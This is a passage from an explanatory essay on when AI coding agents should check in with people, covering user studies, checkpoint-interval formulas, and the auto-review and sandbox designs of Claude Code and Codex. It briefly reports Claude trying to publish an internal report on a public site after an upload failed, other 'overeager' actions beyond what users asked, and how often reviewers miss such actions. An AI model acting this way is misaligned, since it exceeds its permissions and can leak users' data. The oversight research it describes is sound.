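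Switching to another task fills the wait, but it can tire developers and leave them knowing less about each project. Tornhill writes in *Compressed Cognition* that agents let him stay with the larger problem for longer, but the decisions come so quickly that he usually needs a break after a couple of hours. The developer slhck used to know nearly everything about current projects, but no longer does now that several agents can move several tasks forward at once. To be able to return to a task after two or three days, slhck has each agent write a handoff document with the original goal, the work done so far, the next steps and any surprises.

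Agents, like people, do worse when they switch between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared seven coding agents on the same tasks with and without switching between unfinished work in one session. Switching lowered the completion rate by 6 to 15 percentage points and raised the cost. A person who runs several agents can avoid this by giving each task its own session, but then the person has to do all the switching.

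Long runs suit some tasks better than others. In *Lean into the latency*, coreyja hands most tasks to an agent and reviews the plan or pull request it returns, but stays with the agent for exploratory work, such as designing an interface or making sense of a problem. Once the problem is well defined, an agent can work on it in the background.

### Less effort, and perhaps less understanding

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled comparison of a coding assistant and a more autonomous agent. In spring 2025, 20 students solved programming tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions while the person runs the commands, and with OpenHands, which edits files and runs code by itself. Each student used each tool for 40 minutes, in random order. All of them already used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent before.

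| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's time on a correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The difference in correct solutions was statistically significant, but with so few students it is consistent with about 5 successes with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. Much of OpenHands' advantage came from doing chores for the students, such as installing the right software, which took Copilot users a long time before they could run anything.

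The saving in effort depends on how Chen and colleagues counted effort. With Copilot they counted the whole session. With OpenHands they counted only the time between the agent stopping and starting again, when the student was reading results or writing instructions. The other 15 minutes count as a saving only if the person can use them, and one student complained of "just kind of sitting there". So the study supports long runs for people who have something else to do, since someone with a single task would have finished no sooner.

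Advocates of short steps worry that people will understand less of the agent's work, and there was some sign of this too. A majority of the students (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although this fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Although the students solved more tasks with the agent, they tended to prefer Copilot for future work. Practice might change that, and so might the much better agents of late 2026.

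An agent can keep people informed without stopping its work. Kirmayr and colleagues tested this with 45 employees of a car company, who sat in a mock-up car and gave a voice assistant multi-part requests. In one, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, plan the route and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version of the assistant stayed silent until it finished, while the other reported its plans and results about every five seconds. Both versions took the same time, either 26 or 45 seconds. Every participant tried both, with and without a simulated driving task.

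The reports reduced people's mental load by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because people were less frustrated, although the researchers had expected the load to rise. Trust rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The largest effect was on perceived speed, which rose by about 1.2 points out of seven although the assistant was no faster.

This is decent evidence that people want an agent to stop partly so they can know what is going on. But the gain in trust is small. The researchers also scripted the assistant's replies and didn't test whether anyone would notice a mistake, so people may have trusted it more without supervising it any better. Kirmayr and colleagues doubt that the results apply to agents that work for many minutes, because constant updates would probably overwhelm people, or to coding assistants, where reading updates takes attention away from reading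 code.

In interviews afterwards, participants wanted many reports from a new assistant and fewer once it had proved reliable. Most still wanted the assistant to check with them before consequential actions such as sending email, and reports don't replace those checks. For runs that last hours, UX Tigers recommends visible progress, a way to correct the agent partway through, and a reminder of the person's original request.

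### Somebody still has to review the work

The main objection to long runs is that they move the person's work to the end without reducing it. If agents produce twice as much code, somebody has to review twice as much, and the reviewer may not be the person whose time the agents saved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company until April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, and the company gave them unlimited use of AI tools. By the end of the study, output per person had nearly doubled. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled had also nearly doubled, and the extra ones were larger. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes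 without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, as did later fixes. That counts in favour of long runs, since the predicted surge in bad code didn't happen. But a flat rate on twice as many changes means about twice as many changes to undo, and neither measure would detect code that works but that nobody understands. The study also covers every kind of AI use at the company, from light editing to agents that wrote whole pull requests, so it can't isolate the effect of longer runs.

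The review burden has also reached open-source projects, where reviewers are often volunteers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 responses, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person working with an AI closed without any explicit review. When nobody reviews a change, the catch rate in the one-stop rule is zero. The paper also found that contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

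Review isn't the only human work that can fall behind when agents speed up coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of the AI tools they used. Developers made 40% more commits (saved sets of code changes) with autocomplete alone, 140% more once interactive agents were included, and 180% more when autonomous agents were added. But the 180% gain in commits shrank to 50% for projects and 30% for releases. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to human bottlenecks, because AI is a poor substitute for the human work that remains.

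Adding autonomous agents took the increase in commits from 140% to 180%, or from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original number, a rise of about 17%. Adding interactive agents to autocomplete had raised commits by about 71%. So most of the gain in coding activity came while a person was still closely involved, and autonomous agents added relatively little. They were also the newest of the three tools, so their share may well have grown since the paper appeared in May 2026.

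Anthropic makes a more direct claim for fewer prompts. It reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But these people chose auto mode, and early adopters of a new tool are often the most productive already. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI were producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their coworkers before they adopted it. A similar difference could easily explain some of the 25%. A fair test would assign the setting at random and count something closer to finished work than pull requests.

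In the interview that Dubach summarises, Karpathy could no longer remember when he had last corrected an agent, but he still felt he was "becoming a bottleneck" in knowing what to build and how to direct the agents. Some of their code also gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" because, although it worked, it was bloated, repetitive and brittle.

That is less of a problem for AutoResearch or Nuro's overnight runs, where a score replaces much of the human review. Most software has no such score, and many people who delegate heavily still step in before the end. slhck wants to step in after the agent has investigated the problem, before any major architectural decision, at each handoff, and before a release. slhck increasingly leaves the rest to the agents.

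## Calculating when an agent should check in

Advocates of short steps and of long runs both argue mostly from experience. Other researchers calculate how long an agent should work between check-ins. They look for the interval that minimizes the total time lost to checks and errors, and it usually falls between the two extremes.

The idea of calculating when to check in is older than AI agents. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for calculating how long the supervisor of a process should wait between checks. The supervisor resets the controls after each check, and the procedure estimates in advance how much the next check is likely to be worth.

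### The square-root rule

The simplest version comes from mainframe computers. A long job could crash at any time, so operators saved its state every so often and restarted it from the last save, called a checkpoint. Saving too often wasted machine time, and saving too rarely meant repeating hours of work. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, complained that operators were relying on rules of thumb and derived a formula to replace them:

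interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

At one computer centre, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, so the formula put the best interval between saves at about 21 minutes. Researchers and operators have used the formula ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

The same reasoning works for an agent. Let λ be the chance that the agent gets a step wrong (1 − *p*), *c* the cost of a check-in, and *w* the cost per step of diagnosing an error and redoing the work. If the person checks every *k* steps, checking costs *c*/*k* per step. An error falls about halfway between two check-ins on average, so each one costs about *wk*/2. The total cost per step is

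*c*/*k* + λ*wk*/2,

which is lowest when the two parts are equal, at

*k* = √(2*c*/(λ*w*)).

Suppose a check-in takes 10 seconds, and each step takes 3 seconds to diagnose and 10 to redo, so *w* = 13. If the agent gets 9% of steps wrong, the person should check about every 4 steps. If it gets 1% wrong, they should check about every 12. The costs in the first case look like this:

| Steps between check-ins | Checking, seconds per step | Errors, seconds per step | Total |
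|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |

The rule works well even with a rough estimate of the error rate. An interval half or twice the ideal length is only about 25% worse than the ideal, and the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of four to put the interval that far off. The ideal interval also grows slowly as agents improve. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors, its ideal interval is only about three times as long.

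As in the earlier 1,000-line example, reading takes the same total time in one sitting or ten, so the only part of a stop that affects how far apart check-ins should be is the fixed time it takes however much there is to read. If stops had no fixed time, the best interval would be a single step.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each depending on the one before, and got about 4.9% of steps wrong. Without checks, it got 51 of 100 chains right. The researchers then had a program check the work at fixed intervals and send the model back to the last correct point if it found an error. Their formula correctly predicted which of the intervals they tried would require the least total work: 4 steps when a check took as much work as one step, 8 when it took four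 times as much, and 16 when it took sixteen times as much.

This is good evidence for the arithmetic, but the checker was a program that never missed an error. Their rule also has no 2 under the square root, because a failed check throws away the whole stretch of work. A person who finds the first wrong step can keep everything before it, so they lose only half the stretch on average and can wait about 40% longer between check-ins.

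Young assumed that operators notice a crash at once, but an agent's error can stay hidden. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied the equivalent problem in large computers, where data can become corrupted without warning. If operators find the corruption late, every copy they have kept may already contain it. Verifying the data can prevent this, but it adds overhead. Similarly, an agent's work still needs to be checked for errors even if it is saved regularly.

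### How people deal with an agent's errors

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model, and began by watching how people handle an agent's mistakes. Eight people each supervised five tasks run on three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The tasks were planning a trip, filling a shopping cart with pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task, and checked the others only at the end.

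Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end, but they didn't want to check everything either. One said of checking everything, "I'd rather do it myself." Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take over at any time.

When something had gone wrong, most people went through the same four stages:

1. *Confirm.* They compared the final screen with what they had wanted.
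2. *Diagnose.* They went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one, such as a click on 9 July when the agent's own list said 4 July.
3. *Correct.* They told the agent what to do instead.
4. *Redo.* They waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

Of the 40 trials, 35 reached the second stage and 33 the third. Two experienced Overcooked players skipped straight to the key moments of the game, and in two of the invoice trials people preferred to download the spreadsheet and fix it themselves. In five trials, people missed an error.

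### Working backwards from the last step

The model turns these stages into seconds. Let *i* be the last step that the person has verified and *j* the next check-in. Let *V*(*i*) be the expected time from *i* to the end of the task under the best schedule. If the next check-in is at *j*, the expected time is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = confirm + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × (diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)),

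where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*i*) is the smallest *T*[*i*, *j*] over all possible choices of *j*.

The person always spends time confirming. If every step since *i* is correct, they carry on from *j*. If *m* is the first wrong step, they inspect every step from *i* + 1 to *m*, explain the correction and wait for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*. They then continue from step *m* − 1, the last step they can be sure of. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

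Zhou and colleagues solve this by working backward from the end of the task. After the second-to-last step, the only option is a final check, so the time it takes is easy to calculate. One step earlier there are two options, and the calculation can reuse the result it already has. It continues this way back to the start. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the method only has to calculate 136 values of *T*[*i*, *j*]. It can ignore correction time because the person has to explain each correction no matter when they find the error.

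A two-step task is small enough to work by hand. Suppose each step is 90% reliable, confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing takes 3 seconds per step, and redoing takes 10 seconds per step. Once the person has verified step 1, only the final check is left:

*V*(1) = 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 10 + *V*(1)), so *V*(1) ≈ 12.56 seconds.

*V*(1) appears on both sides because the agent might get the step wrong again. From the start of the task, the person can either wait for the end review or check after each step. If *E* is the expected time with end review,

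*E* = 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 20 + *E*) + 0.09 × (6 + 10 + 12.56), so *E* ≈ 16.5 seconds.

The 0.1 is the chance of an error in step 1, which means redoing both steps. The 0.09 is the chance that step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong. If *S* is the expected time when the person checks each step,

*S* = 10 + 0.9 × 12.56 + 0.1 × (3 + 10 + *S*), so *S* ≈ 25.1 seconds.

End review is better here, because the extra check takes 10 seconds and usually finds nothing. The answer flips if the agent gets only half its steps right and confirming takes 2 seconds:

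| Reliability per step | Time to confirm | End review | Check each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds |
| 90% | 2 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| 50% | 10 seconds | 67.5 seconds | 66.0 seconds |
| 50% | 2 seconds | 43.5 seconds | 34.0 seconds |

In this example, cheap checks alone don't change the answer, but poor reliability does.

### Simulated schedules

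Zhou and colleagues ran the method on a simulated 16-step image-editing task and varied the agent's reliability. At 70% or below, the best schedule had a check-in after nearly every step. The number of check-ins fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final one was left. The square-root rule is consistent with the result at 99%. It gives an interval of 12 steps, but in a 16-step task a single final check would take about 27 seconds in total, slightly less than the roughly 28 seconds for two evenly spaced checks.

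At low reliability, the published formula seems to give fewer stops than the simulation. With 70% reliability and the same times as in the two-step example, each finished step takes about 17 seconds with a check every second step and about 20 seconds with a check every step.

The method can also handle steps that differ in reliability or in how long they take to confirm. When the simulated agent had four unreliable steps in the middle of the task, the check-ins clustered around them. When confirming took longer towards the end of the task, the later check-ins were further apart.

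The researchers also compared their schedule with random ones, in which every step had the same chance of being a check-in. They simulated 5,000 runs at each frequency. The average time was longest when check-ins were very rare or very frequent. The calculated schedule did slightly better than the best random one, which had the same number of check-ins, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right number rather than from placing them well. A fixed rule such as "every four steps" might do just as well, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one.

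### The experiment with 48 people

The main experiment compared the calculated check-ins with end review. Each of the 48 participants supervised simulated agents on three tasks (shopping, image editing and Overcooked), once with each method. The researchers fixed the agents' speed and planted one error in each of these six trials, copying mistakes that real agents had made. In the shopping task, for example, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. Each participant also did a seventh trial with no error, so that they wouldn't always expect one.

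With end review, a task took 264.70 seconds on average. With the calculated check-ins it took 228.86 seconds, which is 13.54% less. The saving varied between tasks:

| Task | Steps | Assumed reliability per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.6% |

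With intermediate check-ins, people spent more time confirming in total, but 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because they only had to think about the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate check-ins and seven preferred end review. Most (77%) disagreed that the check-ins disrupted their flow.

Their instincts about where to check were less reliable. Some wanted fewer check-ins on tasks that seemed trivial, such as shopping, and were then frustrated when the agent made mistakes. Shopping had the lowest reliability per step of any task.

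The 13.54% figure is probably too high for everyday use, because all six compared trials contained an error. At the reliabilities the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra check-ins can only slow those runs down. If an error-free run loses about 12 seconds, roughly what people lost when the error came late, the average saving falls from 36 seconds to about 20. Real runs can also contain several errors, which would increase the saving.

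### Why early check-ins are worth most

The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. Compared with reviewing only at the end, intermediate check-ins reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. If an agent goes wrong at step 2 of 12, 11 steps need redoing after an end review, but only three after a check at step 4. If it goes wrong at step 12, only one step needs redoing either way, and the earlier check-ins will have found no error.

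Real agents often go wrong early too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents working in a terminal. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The run typically became unrecoverable around step 12 and showed no outward sign of trouble until around step 16. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) puts the decisive step later, at 28%, but the agent was usually still just reading at that point, and in 35 of 47 runs the step came no later than the agent's first edit.

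These figures don't prove that early steps are riskier than later ones. An agent with a constant 10% chance of error at every step would make its first mistake by step 7 in about half of its runs. When the error rate and costs are constant, it is best to spread check-ins fairly evenly. So the 29% saving is a good reason to have a check-in near the start, but not to put most of them there.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, assume that a person can review the work a fixed number of times and that each review takes longer than the last because there is more to read. They prove that, under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on. If review time grows quickly enough, all the reviews should come at the very start.

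They tested six schedules on two tasks of ten stages each: writing the related-work section of a research paper and building a web page. Language models played the reviewers, who knew what the finished work should look like, and also scored the results out of 10.

| Reviews after stages | Related-work section | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
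| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Any three reviews were better than none, but their timing made almost no difference to the related-work sections. For web pages, spreading the reviews out worked better than bunching them at the start or the end. Luo and Ding treat the 2, 5, 8 schedule as an alternative to their principle, but it also satisfies the principle, because its gaps of two, three and three stages never shrink. The early schedules had a lower cost only because the researchers measured cost by how much work existed at each review.

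Whether that is the right measure depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues assume that nobody needs to reread verified steps, and their participants confirmed faster when they had fewer new steps to consider. This assumption suits a list of purchases, or code changes that a person can review one at a time. An essay has to hold together as a whole, so its reviewer may have to reread it from the beginning each time, which would make later reviews take longer.

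When an agent should check in also depends on what information it lacks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and gave it to the agent partway through. On one set of tasks, when the missing information was the goal, agents that received it 10% of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. That fell to 50% if they received it at 30%, and to 39% at 70%, about the same as agents that never received it. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly and helped slightly until about halfway, but agents that received it at 90% did worse than those that never did. Some of these results rest on very few tasks, but they suggest that the first check-in should settle what the person wants.

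A person who only looks at results at that point may find nothing wrong. In the terminal runs, the agent had often already failed by step 8, but the failure wouldn't show for another eight steps. Automatic tools also have trouble finding early mistakes. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes one that found the decisive error in 54% to 57% of cases when the error was in the middle of the run, but in only 19% to 26% when it was in the first fifth. An early mistake is often a misunderstanding of the task, and every later step is consistent with it. An early check-in therefore works better if the agent explains how it understands the task and what it plans to do.

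### What the calculation leaves out

In the human experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule only with end review. Their reasons are that existing agents work that way, and that adding other hand-made schedules would have multiplied the conditions without a principled comparison. That is reasonable for a first experiment, but end review is easy to beat when every compared trial contains an error. The experiment can't show that people would do better with calculated check-ins than with simple plan approval or a single check a third of the way through.

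The reliabilities of 87.5% to 93% came from agents available in 2025, and many newer agents are more reliable. At 99.9% reliability, with the same times as before, the square-root rule gives an interval of about 39 steps, longer than any task in the experiment. The method still works, but for most short tasks the result would be to review only at the end.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the reliability estimate should change as the agent works. The system can start with an estimate from past performance and update it whenever a person judges a step right or wrong. Suppose the starting estimate counts as ten observed steps, nine of them correct. After ten more correct steps, the estimate rises from 90% to 95% and the interval between check-ins from about 3.9 steps to 5.5. If two of those ten steps are wrong instead, the estimate falls to 85% and the interval to 3.2. This would give a new agent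 more check-ins at first, which is how one participant wanted to treat a new employee. But a step that the person wrongly approves counts as a success, so a careless reviewer would lengthen the interval even when the agent's reliability didn't justify it.

The model also gives every second equal weight, including the time a person spends waiting. In the experiment, the agent's work took 78% of the total time. Someone who does other work in the meantime loses very little when the agent repeats a step. If a check-in takes two minutes of their time, as in the earlier example, and only the 3 seconds of diagnosis count as time lost to errors, the best interval at a 9% error rate rises from about 4 steps to about 30.

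Time also doesn't measure the harm from a payment to the wrong person or a permanently deleted file. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest adding money and risk to the redo cost and requiring stops before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. The mandatory stops are safer because an irreversible action has no redo time, so the schedule would otherwise depend on someone's guess at a number for it.

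The most serious assumption is that a person who checks always finds the error. The researchers' first study contradicts this, since people missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a hotel that was arguably wrong but defensible. In the other three, which used Overcooked, people noticed a problem but didn't identify the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

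The square-root rule can allow for this. If each check-in has an independent chance *h* of catching an error, an error survives for 1/*h* check-ins on average, and the best interval becomes

*k* = √(*c*/(λ*w*(1/*h* − 1/2))).

With *h* = 0.875, the interval only falls from 4.1 steps to 3.6. With a catch rate of 13.6%, it falls to about one step, so a very poor reviewer should apparently check at almost every step. Under the one-stop rule, by contrast, a poor reviewer made a stop less worthwhile.

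The difference is that the new formula assumes the reviewer has a fresh chance of catching an error at every check-in, and it includes no final review. In practice, someone who misses an error once may well miss it again for the same reason. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people often checked the parts of a task that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Repeating the same checks would not find those errors. A designer with a poor reviewer would do better to change what the reviewer looks at before changing how often they look.

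### Limited attention and cheaper redo

A schedule can also start from the number of actions that a person should review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share to leave unreviewed. If *r* is the cost of reviewing an action, *d* the expected harm from leaving one unreviewed, and β how quickly harm grows as unreviewed actions build on each other, the best share is

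(*r* − *d*)/(2β*d*),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. In the book's low-stakes example, *d* is about a third of *r* and β is 1.5, and the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. The formula captures the way that errors spread, but doesn't say which 22% to review. For a person setting up an agent, that is often the harder question.

Both this formula and the square-root rule assume that the burden of a check is fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that checks draw on a limited supply of attention, so a stop at a routine action can leave the person less alert for a dangerous one, and adding stops can make the result worse. The paper supports this with modelling and no human experiment, but if it is right, the burden of a check-in is greater than the seconds it takes, and the best interval is longer than a calculation based on time alone would suggest. *Deliberate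 Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) similarly argues that developers should judge a pause by its effect on other chances for oversight, as well as by the delay.

Developers can also lengthen the best interval by making errors quicker to undo. *RippleCP* (2026) proposes that a coding agent save its state whenever doing so is expected to cut future recovery time by more than the time the save takes. These saves need no human attention. If they cut the time to redo a step from 10 seconds to 2, *w* falls from 13 to 5, and the best interval at a 9% error rate rises from about 4 steps to nearly 7.

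But returning to a save only helps if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent's plan or policy was faulty, and the agent would have followed it again. Those runs needed a person or some other check to catch the fault.

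## Stopping only before risky actions

The calculations above treat most of an agent's steps as alike, although a single step can delete a database. People who want agents to stop only before risky actions would give them more freedom with actions that people can undo than with those they can't, instead of counting steps.

Of the nine steps in the like button example, only the one that changes the database might justify stopping. Even that step wouldn't justify it if the database were a practice copy on the programmer's own computer.

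The risk depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Git, the program most developers use to store versions of their code, has a command that returns a project to its last saved version. This is harmless if everything is saved, but it destroys any unsaved work. Sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private, but may be a leak if it is public. Coding agents handle these differences with sandboxes, fixed rules and automatic reviewers.

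### Sandboxes, rules and reviewers

A sandbox limits the damage an action can do, whoever approved it. This makes *L* smaller in the one-stop rule, so fewer actions are worth stopping for. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

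Fixed rules compare each action with a list. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets an action run, an ask rule prompts the user for permission, and a deny rule blocks the action in every mode, including bypassPermissions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a person who wants to approve every push (an upload of code to a shared repository). An ask rule for the push command requires that approval and leaves other actions to auto mode. The person could instead tell the agent not to push, but Claude Code may lose that instruction when it condenses a long conversation.

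Rules are predictable but crude. Someone tired of prompts may allow every command that begins with "python", and since a Python program can do almost anything, that rule removes most of the protection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users of Codex had done this. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules were about as broad. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) directly tests whether users' own rules protect them.

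An automatic reviewer can take circumstances into account, because it reads some of the conversation as well as the proposed action. Nobody has to wait for a person to answer, so *q* is small. But the reviewer can be wrong, and it may judge the same action differently another time.

A person can use all of these together. Deny rules block actions that should never happen, the reviewer judges any action the rules don't block, and the sandbox contains the damage if the reviewer gets it wrong.

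### What happens to an action in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode relies mainly on the reviewer and doesn't require a sandbox. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March, and it became available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week.

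Claude Code first checks each action the agent proposes against the user's rules. If no rule settles it, the agent can usually read and search files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. The main exceptions are edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration. Anthropic exempts the other edits because people can inspect them later through version control, so checking each one would only slow the agent down.

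Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. In the like button job, the three reads and three edits would run unreviewed, and the reviewer would check the three commands. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores the user's broadest allow rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands run without review.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions apart from reads and searches, and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't see the results of earlier actions either, because those can contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a file or web page to hijack the agent. A separate filter scans results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

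Anthropic tried showing the reviewer more and less than this. The reviewer was worse at spotting actions that went too far when it was also given the agent's explanations and results. When given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The reviewer starts with a quick yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking. If the quick answer is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks these actions by default, among many others:

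- releasing software to a live system
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- running code that the agent has just downloaded
- permanently destroying files that existed before the session
- merging a change that no person has approved
- disabling a test that guards security

Before some commands that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

The user can clear most blocks by asking for the exact action that was blocked. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. However, the reviewer is supposed to block leaks of code or secrets even if the user asks for them, so a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

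When an action is blocked, the agent is told to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and returns to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action in the prompt, and any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer the prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit, but by September it refused the action and let the agent continue.

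### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published error rates in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic's staff. The overeager ones were real cases of Claude going further than the user wanted, and Anthropic generated the leaks artificially. The second check removes nearly all the mistaken blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant but also the least certain, because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

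In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

Even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions, most of its blocks may well be mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure). Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 safe ones, so five blocks in six would be wrong. That would be intolerable if each wrong block stopped the work, but in auto mode the agent usually only has to retry once.

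Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the user would do otherwise. It is a big improvement for someone who had turned off all prompts, and arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully.

### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex has the same parts but puts the sandbox first. OpenAI's documentation separates the sandbox mode, which limits what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to ask. The sandbox can be read-only, let Codex write in the project folder, or be off altogether. OpenAI lists three common approval policies:

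| Approval policy | When Codex asks |
|---|---|
| untrusted | Before running any command outside a trusted set |
| on-request | When it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| never | Never |

Another setting determines who answers approval requests. The user does by default, but can hand eligible requests to Auto-review, a separate agent that can approve or refuse them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but leaves the permissions and the sandbox the same. Auto-review never examines actions that the sandbox already allows.

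Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, taking two hours in total at ten seconds a prompt. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

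Much of that saving comes from the sandbox, which handled 93% of the actions without review. The number left to review depends on how well the sandbox fits the work. OpenAI advises people who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's limits rather than teach the reviewer to approve more. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, in which Codex must stay in a sandbox and can reach expected websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

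Codex's reviewer receives the results of earlier actions and can look up information, while Claude Code's receives neither those results nor the agent's comments. If Codex's reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed, Codex ends the turn instead of switching to permission prompts.

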